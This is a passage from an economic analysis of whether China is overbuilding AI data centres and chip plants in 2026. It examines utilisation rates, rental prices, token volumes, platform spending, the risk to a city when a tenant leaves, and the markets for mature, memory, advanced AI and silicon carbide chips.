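A national racking rate of 71.4 percent, reports of new centres that are 80 percent unused, and a busy centre in Lichuan could therefore all be accurate. National figures may improve, since MIIT has built an automated system to monitor computing facilities across the country (China Electronics News, 2026). Gao Wen, who directs a large research laboratory in Shenzhen, said in July that 70 percent of the country's computing resources were in a single database with live information on how each centre is running (IT之家, *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%*,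 2026). If the government published allocated and effective rates for AI centres from this database, it could settle much of the argument about idle capacity.

### Why idle machines don't relieve the shortage

Zheng told the conference that China's real problem is having too much computing and too little at the same time, Yicai Global reported. An hour on an accelerator is useful only if the chip, its connections, its location and its software all suit the job. This makes computing time less interchangeable than the electricity delivered to a customer, though the two are often compared.

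#### Chips and clusters

Large training jobs need big clusters, while a company that runs a finished model may need only a few accelerators. China had 42 large intelligent computing clusters at the end of 2025, according to Global Times. Spare machines spread across many small centres don't help a company that needs a large cluster.

Some small centres can't run the largest models well. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so the operator has to split the model between at least two servers and connect them fast enough that users don't notice the split. A centre with older chips, less memory or slow connections may only be able to offer smaller models, which usually sell for less.

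#### Hours of the day

Capacity is tight at busy times and idle at others, and Zheng noted that operators have no time-of-use prices to even out demand. Suppose a chatbot company uses 900 of the 1,000 accelerators for eight hours a day and 300 for the other sixteen. Average use is only 50 percent, but another customer who wants 200 accelerators during the eight busy hours can't get them.

If the chatbot company pays 10 yuan an hour, and only for the hours it uses, the owner loses about 5 million yuan a year. The owner could rent another 600 accelerators each night to customers whose work can wait, for 4 yuan an hour. Running costs are 2 yuan an hour, so this would add 7 million yuan a year and turn the loss into a small profit. Under a fixed long-term lease, the chatbot company would pay for the idle hours, so it would have the same reason to resell them.

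This kind of idle capacity is the easiest to use, though some of it is unavoidable. Sun Tianyin, a Tsinghua University researcher who also runs a technology company, suggested moving flexible computing jobs to other hours and places, which could make better use of wind and solar power.

#### Regions

Customers for AI computing are often in places short of power rather than where power is cheap. According to IT之家, the east had 55.9 percent of China's intelligent computing capacity in June 2026, the west 32.6 percent, the central provinces 10.6 percent and the northeast less than 1 percent.

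The west therefore makes up too much of the total to be mostly empty by the official measure. If the regional shares applied to racks and the west's racking rate were 25 percent, the rest of the country would have to average 94 percent to produce a national rate of 71.4 percent. The 20 to 30 percent range more likely comes from particular centres, an earlier date or a stricter measure of use.

Western centres still have disadvantages. The Strategist reports that some were built without enough fibre-optic cable to move large amounts of data, and that they struggled to find skilled workers and local customers. It overstates the problem for many uses when it argues that the centres are too far from users to run models, which requires quick responses. A delay of a few hundredths of a second hardly matters to someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer. Distance is a much bigger problem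 for a factory robot, or for a customer who has to pay to send huge files across the country.

Cheap power also gives western data centres only a small advantage. The Strategist compares distributed solar power at as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. An H100 uses roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the largest saving would be about 0.36 yuan an hour. In the hypothetical cluster, which charges 10 yuan an hour, that lowers the break-even utilisation rate from 57 to 55 percent. A western data centre would lose this benefit if it rented out three percentage points less of its capacity than an eastern one.

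#### Software

Most AI software was first written for Nvidia's chips and programming tools. To move a program to a Huawei accelerator, engineers may have to replace parts of the code, test whether it gives the same results and then improve its speed. A large AI company can spread the cost of this work over many thousands of accelerators, but a small firm that wants to rent eight for a month will probably go elsewhere.

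Liang says less powerful Chinese computing capacity is underused partly because of software compatibility problems, poor scheduling and weak coordination between supply and demand. In April 2026 CAICT also listed mixed hardware among the problems holding the industry back. A centre that buys 500 accelerators from one maker and 500 from another has in practice two clusters of 500, because few customers can use both for one job. Software is a bigger problem for local projects than for private ones because the government requires state-funded data centres to use domestic chips.

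### Empty racks and full buildings

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, surveyed more than 1,000 facilities building by building and found over 24 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity in China, as Everlyn and colleagues reported in September 2026. About 20 GW more was in the pipeline with delivery dates, and developers had announced about another 30 GW. Building all of it would roughly triple China's capacity.

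China had 13.73 million standard racks at the end of 2025, according to official figures reported by Global Times. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would total about 34 GW, 10 GW more than SemiAnalysis found nine months later. The two counts may cover different sites, and a standard rack is only a unit of account. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

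They also found high vacancy and strong price competition alongside a shortage of AI capacity, a mismatch they trace first to the industry's history. State telecom carriers held most of the market in the 2010s and still own a third of capacity. The industry grew by serving retail customers, who rent a few racks at a time. AI companies now want whole buildings with far more power per rack. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as four standard racks provide. A hundred empty racks scattered around an old building are therefore of little use to a company that wants to install thousands of accelerators.

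Large modern sites seem to have found customers much more easily. GDS and VNET, two US-listed data centre companies, signed orders for 1.3 GW of wholesale capacity in the first half of 2026. These orders are customer commitments, so they are better evidence of demand than any utilisation rate.

SemiAnalysis sells the dataset behind these findings and announced them in a preview for potential buyers, so it benefits if readers decide that free estimates are unreliable. The dataset's first version also counts data centres of all kinds, with AI capacity to be covered separately later, so the 24 GW figure does not measure AI computing. But the main finding, that vacancy and shortage coexist, agrees with what Liang and Zheng reported independently.

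The pipeline is a more serious warning than the vacancy rate. To get from 2,592 EFLOPS to the official target of 9,800, China would have to add the equivalent of about 7.2 million H100s, which would need around 11 GW at 1.5 kilowatts each. The dated pipeline is nearly twice that, excluding 30 GW of other announced projects. This comparison is rough because some of the new buildings will hold ordinary servers, and Chinese accelerators often use more power for the same work, while newer chips use less.

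According to SemiAnalysis, developers in China can finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year. Export controls, however, limit the supply of advanced chips. If chips remain the bottleneck, more buildings will mostly add halls that lack equipment and won't end the shortage of AI computing.

### Which capacity is surplus and which is short

The evidence is strong enough to distinguish the main kinds of capacity, but nobody has published a reliable count of the idle accelerators in each.

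| Capacity | Position in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Large clusters of advanced accelerators | Short | More advanced chips |
| Small local centres with weak or mixed chips | Often underused | Better software or new chips |
| Remote centres with good chips | Varies by site | Better networks, customers whose work can wait |
| Night and other off-peak hours | Often idle | Lower off-peak prices |
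| Older halls that rent out single racks | High vacancy | More power and cooling, or ordinary servers |

Some of this idle capacity is only mismatch. Off-peak hours and remote clusters with good chips could relieve part of the shortage fairly soon.

Overcapacity is most likely at small centres with weak accelerators. Better software would help some of them, but it can't add memory to old chips, and the chips lose value while engineers develop the software.

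The shortage of advanced computing is therefore a poor reason to build another small centre. Xie Rendong of Tencent's cloud business told the November conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, but a city can't meet that demand with accelerators customers don't want. Before approving a new centre, the city would need to know which chips the centre will get, what software they run and who has agreed to rent them.

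## Whether demand for AI computing can pay for it

Computing can be in short supply even if customers won't cover its cost, because demand also rises when computing is cheap or someone else is paying for it. The third premise of the March 2026 warning is that viable demand will grow more slowly than capacity. To test that premise, we need to know who rents the machines and where their money comes from.

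### Four kinds of buyer

| Buyer | Source of the money | Viable demand? | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers paying full cost | Income from their own work | Yes | Cheaper alternatives, a bad year in their own market |
| Large platforms buying ahead of revenue | Advertising, games, shopping | Yes, while the other businesses can pay | Weak AI revenue, pressure from investors |
| Firms using computing vouchers | Partly a city or ministry | Only if they would stay at full price | The end of the vouchers |
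| Users following government targets | Public budgets | Mostly no | Budget cuts, a change of policy |

**Customers paying full cost** are the easiest to classify. A computing rental dealer told Gao (2026), in *AI淘金潮下，算力租赁到底有多赚钱？*, that the best tenants are big game companies, which have steady cash flow and don't worry much about price. The dealer turns away AI start-ups with a few dozen employees. Video generation also attracts paying customers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the exception in China, where text models and general assistants earn little from domestic users. Chinese AI labs increasingly depend on foreign customers for growth, so their demand for computing could fall if governments restricted foreign access to Chinese models.

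**The large platforms** are Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. They pay data centre owners the full price, mostly from their own profits, so their demand is viable under the definition used here. But they are paying for much of the computing before they know whether AI will earn the money back.

A computing voucher covers part of a firm's bill for renting machines. *China doubles down on AI* (Nurmamat, August 2025) reported that the NDRC would keep issuing them. Suppose a data centre charges 7 yuan per accelerator-hour and a voucher covers half. A start-up that values an hour at only 4 yuan will rent, because it pays 3.50, but it will leave when the voucher runs out. A drug developer that would have paid 8 yuan anyway gets the same discount and will stay. The data centre receives 7 yuan from each, so its owner can't tell from the accounts which customer would pay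 full price. The share of customers who renew without a voucher would be much better evidence of demand at that price.

Vouchers can fill a local data centre but are small next to the national market. Hohhot has 128 million yuan a year for vouchers and other support. If all of it went on vouchers covering half the price of computing at 7 yuan per accelerator-hour, it would keep about 4,200 accelerators busy all year. If the city also owns the data centre, part of the centre's revenue is the city's own money.

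**Use ordered by government targets** comes from agencies and state firms that adopt AI because the AI Plus programme requires it. People in the rental business told Gao that universities and state-owned companies buy Chinese accelerators mostly to comply with policy. Some of these users will find AI useful and become ordinary customers. The others will stop when their budgets shrink, and Arcesati notes that many of the local governments joining AI Plus are already short of cash.

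### What the token figures measure

The most striking evidence of demand is the number of tokens (units of text, often a word or part of one) that AI models process in China. The daily total rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026, according to China National Radio's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍* (2026). By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to 证券时报's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿*.

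AI agents are a large part of the reason. A chatbot may answer a question in one pass, while an agent searches, reads documents, uses other software and checks its results, and each step consumes tokens.

The recent figures are not entirely consistent. The March total was 40 percent higher than at the end of 2025, so growth would have had to accelerate sharply for the total to more than triple by June. CFi's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a market summary published in December, still gives only 175 trillion. Some of these counts probably cover different companies or different kinds of use. In November, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) again gave a total above 500 trillion as the latest figure, so it is hard to say how much use has grown since June.

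The computing needed per token also varies a lot. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter it uses. If the average model used 10 billion parameters at a time and the chips reached a quarter of their rated speed, 500 trillion tokens a day would occupy about 460 EFLOPS, or a fifth of China's intelligent computing capacity in June. With 30 billion parameters, the share would be nearly two thirds. Training models would add to this total, and reusing earlier computation on repeated text would reduce it.

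Electricity use is a useful check because it is harder to inflate. China's internet data services used more than 60 billion kilowatt-hours from the start of 2026 to mid-September, over 40 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Electricity Council figures in National Business Daily's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026). This is a large increase in activity, but it includes ordinary servers as well as AI.

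Token counts and electricity use don't measure what customers pay. CFi gives an average price of 13.46 yuan per million tokens for Chinese services, less than an eighth of the foreign price. If customers paid that for all 500 trillion daily tokens, Chinese AI companies would take in about 6.7 billion yuan a day, or more than 600 billion a quarter. Alibaba's AI products, among the country's most successful, earned 12.4 billion yuan in the June quarter. Most tokens must therefore be free, used inside the companies, or sold for far less than the average price.

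### What rental prices add

Rental prices are better evidence because someone has to pay them. The price of an Nvidia H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to Kaiyuan Securities' *算力供需缺口持续扩大* (2026). Around Beijing, the monthly rent for an H100 server rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, CFi reports. With eight accelerators in the server, the hourly rent for each rose from about 11 yuan to 16.

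These increases are hard to reconcile with a general glut, but they are partly due to restricted supply. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in November that supply was short through both of China's main routes to Nvidia computing: buying chips that comply with export controls and renting machines abroad. Nvidia now wants its cloud partners abroad to do at least 51 percent of their business with non-Chinese customers. If the restrictions eased, rents in China could fall even if demand kept growing.

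High rents also don't guarantee a profit, because the servers have become more expensive too. *算力租赁“众生相”* (Yin, 2026), a Securities Times survey of more than 70 listed companies, reported that the price of an H200 server rose from 2.3 million yuan at the Spring Festival to 3.8 million in June. Gao's dealer charges Chinese customers up to 105,000 yuan a month to rent one. At that rent, an owner who bought at the Spring Festival would recover the purchase price in 22 months, and one who bought in June would need 36, not counting the cost of power, space, staff and interest.

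A company that rents computing to scientists told Gao that it earns only 5 to 10 percent profit on accelerators because hardware costs have risen faster than it could raise rents. A city that starts building now is in the same position as the June buyer, and also risks rents falling before its facility opens.

The price of the best Nvidia chips may also be a poor guide to what a city can charge for weaker ones. But there is some evidence that demand has spread to weaker chips. Dong Chunhui, the head of a computing rental company, told Yin that Chinese accelerators were mostly idle before October 2025 and had since become hard to get, including Huawei's older 910B. Dong's business benefits when customers believe chips are scarce, so rental prices for these chips would help to check the claim.

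### Is demand growing three times as fast as supply?

Xie Rendong, who works for Tencent's cloud business, claimed that demand is growing three times as fast as supply and that computing rental had risen 62 percent in the first quarter. Yicai Global reports that Xie expects rental to grow from 5 percent of all computing supply to 30 percent within three years. Tencent's cloud business rents out computing, so Xie has an interest in persuading customers to sign contracts before the shortage gets worse.

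Xie's numbers closely match figures from CAICT, which Gao and Kaiyuan Securities also quote. CAICT found that demand for AI computing in the first quarter was 417 percent higher than a year earlier and effective supply was 128 percent higher, so demand grew a little over three times as fast. In CAICT's figures, the 62 percent is how much the rental market grew, to 68 billion yuan, although Xie's remark might suggest that rental prices rose by that much.

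The demand figure is hard to interpret. If supply had met all demand in early 2025, these growth rates would mean that it met only 44 percent a year later. We would expect a shortage that large to raise prices by much more than the 38 percent rise in H100 prices over the winter. Neither Gao nor Kaiyuan Securities explains how CAICT measured unmet demand, and many customers who want computing may not be willing to pay the current price.

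Market size measures customer spending, which grew only half as fast as supply. If rental capacity grew at the same rate as total supply, revenue per unit of capacity fell by about 29 percent. This comparison is rough because the rental market is a small part of the total and the platforms may have added capacity faster than rental companies did. CAICT expects the market to exceed 260 billion yuan in 2026, a level it could reach without any growth after the first quarter.

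Announced orders can also be misleading. Yin reports that Hainan Huatie, an equipment rental company, signed a 3.69 billion yuan computing agreement in March 2025 and ended it about half a year later without carrying it out. In April 2026 a customer of another newcomer halved a 492 million yuan order. According to Dong, though, sellers now break contracts more often than customers do. Dong attributes this to chip prices rising so much that sellers can't deliver at the agreed price, which is what we would expect in a real shortage.

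### The platforms' spending and cash

In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent $20 billion on capital investment, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Everlyn and colleagues found that all three had negative free cash flow for the first time on record, meaning their operations brought in less cash than the companies spent on equipment, buildings and similar assets.

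| Company | Capital spending, Q2 2026 (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Free cash flow (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 67.7 | +75% | −44.7 |
| Tencent | 52.8 | +176% | −13.8 |
| Baidu | 11.4 | +201% | about −8 |

虎嗅's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) estimates that at least 80 percent of capital spending by Alibaba and Tencent was for AI. Alibaba's quarterly profit fell 76 percent, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026).

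The equipment will work for years, so its cost should be spread over that time before it is compared with quarterly revenue. Alibaba had invested 190 billion yuan of its three-year, 380 billion yuan AI infrastructure plan by the end of June, according to TMTPost's *砸向AI，就能重构大厂护城河？* (2026). Spread over five years, that is 9.5 billion yuan a quarter, compared with quarterly AI product revenue of 12.4 billion. The revenue would cover the hardware but leave less than 3 billion for electricity, engineers and everything else. However, some of the hardware also improves Alibaba's shopping and other businesses, whose income is not in that revenue figure. AI product revenue has also more than doubled year on year for twelve quarters in a row, so the investment could still pay off well.

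The growth may be slowing, however. 虎嗅's commentary attributes most of the new AI revenue in 2026 to coding agents and video, and reports that momentum weakened after July. It predicts that the companies will reconsider their spending plans if revenue growth reverses.

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are not about to run out of money. Alibaba had about 521 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of March, according to *二季度自由净现金流出138亿，腾讯AI投资压力有多大？* (李, 2026). That would cover almost three years of outflows at the June quarter's rate. Tencent's free cash flow would have been positive, at 37.6 billion yuan, without its advance payments for computing. Baidu is in a weaker position. Its revenue from renting out accelerators grew 283 percent, but its online marketing revenue, which has long paid for its other projects, fell 19 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Baidu's AI Bet Burns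 Cash as Q2 2026 Results Fall Far Short* (2026).

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had "downside protection" because it could rent out any computing it didn't need. He also claimed that Tencent could now make a profit of more than 30 percent by selling computing it had ordered a few months earlier (郑, 2026, *腾讯盘中跌超3%，二季度资本支出大增、自由现金流为负*).

This argument works if only Tencent has overestimated its needs. But the platforms are betting on much the same products, so if those products don't earn enough, the platforms are likely to find out at about the same time. They would then all offer spare computing to the same customers, and the 30 percent profit could quickly become a loss. Small cities would suffer most, because they would be competing with large clusters of good chips run by experienced engineers.

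### When one large tenant leaves

ByteDance may be the most important customer. Its Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, and Everlyn and colleagues found that the company occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data centre capacity and rents nearly all of it. If ByteDance gave up a quarter of this space, which totals almost 5 GW, it would release about 1.2 GW, close to the combined total that GDS and VNET signed in the first half of 2026.

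ByteDance is private and doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't check how long it can sustain its spending. Most of its data-centre landlords are hard to examine too. GDS and VNET, which are listed and publish accounts, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed from 2024 onwards.

A platform can also stop renting from a data centre company while its own business is doing well. Yin's sources expect large internet companies to build more of their own data centres, which would make it harder for rental companies to renew long contracts. Some demand goes abroad. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware at foreign partners, and Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese platforms to double their overseas leasing between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 GW.

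Suppose a small city owns the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators. One AI company rents 700 of them and local customers rent 100, all at 10 yuan an hour, and the city makes a profit of about 16 million yuan a year. If the AI company leaves, the city runs a loss of 33 million yuan a year. It might eventually find customers for another 350 accelerators at 7 yuan an hour, which would reduce the annual loss to about 18 million yuan.

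Whether the city makes money over the cluster's five-year life depends heavily on when the tenant leaves. If the tenant leaves after three years and the replacements arrive immediately, the city still gains about 13 million yuan, but it loses about 55 million if the tenant leaves after one year. Customers for high-end accelerators usually sign for one to three years, according to Gao, so even a city with a signed lease may have no guaranteed income for the second half of its chips' life.

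Gao also reports that operators use long leases to get bank loans against their accelerators, then use the money to buy more. When a large tenant leaves, the operator loses that tenant's rent and much of its own ability to borrow. In early 2026, 14 of the listed companies in Yin's survey already had debts worth more than 70 percent of their assets.

Large platforms prefer wholesale leases, in which the tenant typically brings its own servers. A city would then risk less money on chips, but without a tenant it would be left with an empty building and a large power connection that few other companies need.

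### If each task needs less computing

A tenant can also stay but rent less computing power if its software becomes more efficient. Language models usually run on accelerators that both process a user's question and generate the answer. Mooncake, a system from computer scientist Zheng Weimin's team, assigns these two jobs to separate groups of accelerators. The same hardware can then handle 75 percent more requests, according to 第一财经, so each request needs about 43 percent less computing.

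If the tenant with 700 accelerators made this improvement, it could do its existing work with 400. The effect on the city would then depend on how many more requests the tenant's users make, perhaps because the service has become cheaper.

| Growth in the tenant's requests | Accelerators the tenant needs | Total rented, with local customers | City's yearly result (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
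| None | 400 | 500 | −5.0 |
| 30% | 520 | 620 | +3.4 |
| 75% | 700 | 800 | +16.1 |
| 130% | 920 | 1,000 (full) | +30.1 |

The common reply to worries that more efficient AI will need less computing is that greater use will more than offset the savings. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. AI in China has followed this pattern since DeepSeek released its efficient model in January 2025. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), an automatically generated summary, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that the cost of tokens had fallen nearly 60 percent since May and that this had increased the use of computing. Nvidia has an interest in making this claim, but GPU rents rose over the same months, which supports it.

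The Jevons argument holds for total use, but it is less reassuring for the city. Someone has to pay for the extra requests, and a platform that offers its chatbot for free spends more as use grows. The new work may also go elsewhere. Systems like Mooncake pass large amounts of data between their two groups of accelerators, so they work best in clusters with fast connections. A small data centre with slow connections may gain little from them, while competing with larger ones that can now answer the same requests for about half the cost.

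## Mature, advanced and power chips

As of late 2026, China's largest contract chipmakers are running at full capacity and raising prices, although a year earlier many analysts thought the country was building far too many chip plants. The premise that capacity will outgrow viable demand therefore looks weaker for chips than for small data centres, at least for now.

The chip industry consists of several markets, because a plant built for one kind of chip can't easily make another. A surplus of silicon carbide power chips, for example, would not relieve a shortage of advanced AI chips. Contract chipmakers, or foundries, make mature chips to other companies' designs, for products from screens to cars. Makers of memory chips, which store data, use dedicated production lines. Advanced AI chips require the most precise equipment China can get. Silicon carbide power chips, which control large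 currents in electric cars, use a different crystal from ordinary chips and need much hotter furnaces.

### Mature chips

SMIC, China's largest foundry, used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 percent in the second, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC calculates this rate by dividing the wafers it produces by its estimated capacity for the quarter. Hua Hong, another large foundry, reached 102.9 percent. A plant can exceed 100 percent because its rated capacity is an estimate based on a typical mix of products. These figures measure output, unlike the racking rate for data centres.

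Both companies were also expanding. SMIC sold 21.4 percent more wafers than a year earlier. Hua Hong sold 11.5 percent more, according to its results announcement, while its utilisation fell from 108.7 percent. The sales and utilisation figures suggest that each company's capacity grew by nearly a fifth over the year. Hua Hong added capacity somewhat faster than it found orders, but its plants had been running above full capacity a year earlier.

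SMIC's accounts give a rough idea of how far demand could fall before the company lost money. In the third quarter, it had revenue of $3.19 billion and an operating profit of $710 million. Production costs were $2.237 billion, including $946 million of depreciation, and overheads were about $243 million. If depreciation and overheads are fixed and all other costs rise and fall with output, SMIC breaks even at about 61 percent utilisation.

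| Price per wafer | SMIC's break-even utilisation |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 61% |
| A year earlier (about 10% lower) | 73% |
| 20% below the 2026 price | 92% |
| 25% below the 2026 price | 105% |

The real rates are probably higher, since SMIC can't cut its payroll in line with output. Even so, SMIC has a comfortable margin at present prices, though it would lose much of it if prices fell by a fifth. A new plant is more exposed because all its depreciation is still to come.

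Demand for mature chips is also uneven. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that demand for phone and consumer chips was weak and would probably keep falling, while car and industrial chips were recovering, Yicai reported. The strongest orders were for chips that support AI hardware, such as those that manage servers' power supply. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a broker's note that recommends buying SMIC's shares, reports that the company has been moving capacity from phone chips to these products. 付 and 王 see no basis for price rises in phone chips or cheaper consumer chips.

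A foundry can therefore correct some mismatch between supply and demand by switching its plants to other chips, which a data centre full of weak accelerators can't do. But a smaller foundry may lack the designs, customers or production processes to switch as easily as SMIC.

Nexchip's 35.5 billion yuan fourth phase in Hefei is due to start production by the end of 2026. The company became known for display drivers, the chips that control the pixels in a screen, and Hefei's display factories are natural customers. But screens mostly go into phones, televisions and computers, so Nexchip is more exposed than SMIC to weak consumer demand.

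The new phase would cost Nexchip about 3.55 billion yuan a year if spread over ten years, not counting staff, materials or interest. New chip plants usually take a year or two to reach full output. Zhao expects capacity to be very tight in 2027 and remain tight until the middle or second half of 2028, so Nexchip's new lines may reach full output just as the shortage ends.

### Were the forecasts of a glut wrong?

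*Semiconductors* (Duchâtel, Šebok and Chang, November 2025), a collection from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, gave the older view. In it, Jeremy Chih-Chen Chang, who heads DSET, wrote that local governments had duplicated foundry and packaging capacity on a large scale, and that China's expansion had trapped world markets in a cycle of oversupply and falling prices. The collection predicted that China would dominate mature chips through low costs.

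This description of the capacity was reasonable, but it did not account for how much the AI boom would increase demand for ordinary chips. Hua Hong raised its prices by an average of 10 to 15 percent in 2026. Its chairman, Bai Peng, said AI had boosted demand for more than half of the end products that use its chips.

China is still adding chipmaking capacity quickly. The industry association SEMI expects China's share of world capacity for 22 to 40 nanometre chips to rise from 37 percent in 2026 to 42 percent in 2028, according to Reuters' *China's Chipmaking Capacity Strained by Accelerating AI Boom* (2026). Even if no other country added capacity, China would have to expand its own by about 23 percent to reach that share. SMIC increased its sales by almost as much in one year, so this growth is not alarming if the boom lasts. The new capacity would be much harder to absorb if demand for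 phone chips stayed weak and orders for AI servers slowed.

The collection also listed targets that its lead author, Mathieu Duchâtel, expected in the 15th Five-Year Plan, including 600 billion chips a year and half of the world's mature-chip capacity by 2030. The national plan set neither. The first would be easy to reach, since China made 484 billion chips in 2025 (Wang, 2026, *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*). The second would be riskier because, if other countries also expanded, China would have to build even more, whether or not customers needed the chips.

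Beijing seems to take the risk seriously. Its September 2026 plan for electronics manufacturing calls for early-warning systems for capacity in each part of the industry, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026).

### Memory and the export boom

China exported $216 billion of integrated circuits in the first seven months of 2026, 99.5 percent more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (Ma, 2026) gives an eight-month total of $256.75 billion. It quotes an analyst, Xiang Ligang, who credited the growth more to the development of China's own chip industry than to the global AI boom.

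Higher prices better explain most of this year's increase. 中财网's *7月AI驱动进出口高增 集成电路价增首度放缓* (2026) cites figures that attribute 115 percentage points of July's 117 percent growth to price and only 2 to volume. 张's *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行，集成电路、自动数据处理设备等产品出口金额翻倍* (2026) reports that exports rose 137.1 percent to $39.6 billion in October, while prices rose an estimated 143 percent. China must therefore have exported slightly fewer chips than a year before. Wen Bin, chief economist at China Minsheng Bank, thought high prices were starting to hold back demand.

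The two foundries' growth came more from volume.

| Growth on a year earlier | Value | Volume | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's chip exports, July 2026 | +117% | about +2 points | about +115 points |
| China's chip exports, October 2026 | +137% | about −2% | about +143% |
| SMIC's sales, third quarter | +34% | +21% | about +11% |
| Hua Hong's sales, third quarter | +20% | +11.5% | about +8% |

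The prices in the table are averages, so they also rise when a company sells more of its expensive products. But this shift is unlikely to explain most of a 143 percent rise, and there is good evidence that memory prices soared. China's state broadcaster identified memory chips as the biggest driver of the export boom. In *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion*, James (2026) also attributed much of the first-half increase to memory prices and noted that the average exported chip was worth only about a dollar.

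Customs figures also include chips that foreign companies make in China, such as Samsung's flash memory from Xi'an and SK Hynix's memory from Wuxi. Some exported chips contain imported parts too. Gao Shiwang, a spokesperson for China's chamber of commerce for machinery and electronics trade, said the rapid growth in chip imports largely reflected strong exports. The export total is therefore a poor measure of how well city-backed plants are doing.

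The 12 Chinese memory companies listed on the mainland nevertheless swung to a combined profit of more than 100 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Listed Memory Chipmakers Swing to Over CNY100 Billion Profit* (2026). In September, 人民網日本語版's *受注は2028年までいっぱい！中国のチップ輸出が激増* (2026) reported that orders stretched to 2028 and that at least one memory maker had more than tripled production in half a year.

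The boom could also reverse fastest in memory. Memory chips are fairly standardised and customers can often switch suppliers, so a surplus is enough to start a price war. Many companies will be able to create a surplus, because high profits give them the money and a reason to expand. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker of working memory, went public in 2026, and Yangtze Memory plans to follow. A supplier of materials to both companies told Reuters in March to expect "large-scale capacity expansion".

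Foreign companies are expanding as well. SEMI expects global spending on equipment for the larger, 12-inch wafers to rise 31 percent to $149 billion in 2026 and to reach $227 billion in 2029, Yicai reported. Those totals cover all kinds of chips, but they mean a lot of capacity will open between 2027 and 2030. The industry can build too much even if each company's plan is sensible, like the ten cities that each expect a fifth of one market.

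Zhao thinks supply of AI-related memory could catch up with demand after mid-2028. If export prices then returned to their 2025 level and volumes stayed the same, the value of China's chip exports would fall by more than half, even with every plant still busy.

One sign of trouble had already appeared in October. Biwin Storage, which makes memory products, more than tripled its inventory in nine months, and its third-quarter profit then fell more than 60 percent from the previous quarter. This shows that some of the memory sold in 2026 went into warehouses, and a manufacturer can't easily tell those sales from lasting demand. However, one company's mistake doesn't prove that there is a glut.

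### Advanced AI chips

SMIC's most advanced stable process, N+2, makes chips roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* reports that it was running above 93 percent of capacity as government-approved chip companies competed for the same wafers. That figure may cover all of SMIC's plants, not just the N+2 lines, since the company-wide rate was 93.7 percent in the second quarter. Either way, there is little sign of spare capacity.

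High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need this fast, stacked memory beside the processor, and Chinese companies make very little of it. Even if SMIC produced more processors, Huawei might not have enough memory to turn them into finished accelerators.

Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025. If all of them had been its 910C, which is rated at about 0.8 petaflops, they would have provided about 650 EFLOPS. To reach the official target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, China needs to add about 1,700 EFLOPS a year. Huawei's 2025 shipments would cover at most 38 percent of that. Other Chinese chips, Nvidia chips and faster new models will supply some of the rest, but Chinese factories would need to expand a great deal before they made more AI chips than the planned data centres need.

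Tom's Hardware also cites an estimate that domestic suppliers will meet about 76 percent of China's demand for AI chips in 2030, in a market worth $67 billion. That would leave about $16 billion for foreign chips or unmet demand. A glut could still occur if AI companies cut their spending. Overbuilding by cities is a less likely cause, because export controls keep most cities out of this market.

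Zhao has warned that the rush to add AI capacity could leave data centres idle, and compared it to building highways before there is traffic. Zhao's company, SMIC, profits when data centres buy Chinese chips, so Zhao had little reason to exaggerate this risk.

### Silicon carbide power chips

Silicon carbide was already in surplus before the AI boom. Chinese companies expanded quickly in the early 2020s because they expected electric cars to need many more silicon carbide chips, which waste less energy than silicon ones. By 2024 two Chinese suppliers, TankeBlue and SICC, had about a third of the world market for silicon carbide wafers. Prices fell sharply, and in June 2025 the American pioneer Wolfspeed, which had also borrowed heavily to build plants, filed for bankruptcy protection.

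Evidence from 2026 is less direct. SMIC's revenue from industrial and car chips more than doubled in a year, judging by their share of its wafer sales, and Hua Hong's rose 38.9 percent to $195 million. Hua Hong also reported growing demand for power devices. But these sales are mainly of silicon chips, so they don't show that silicon carbide plants are full.

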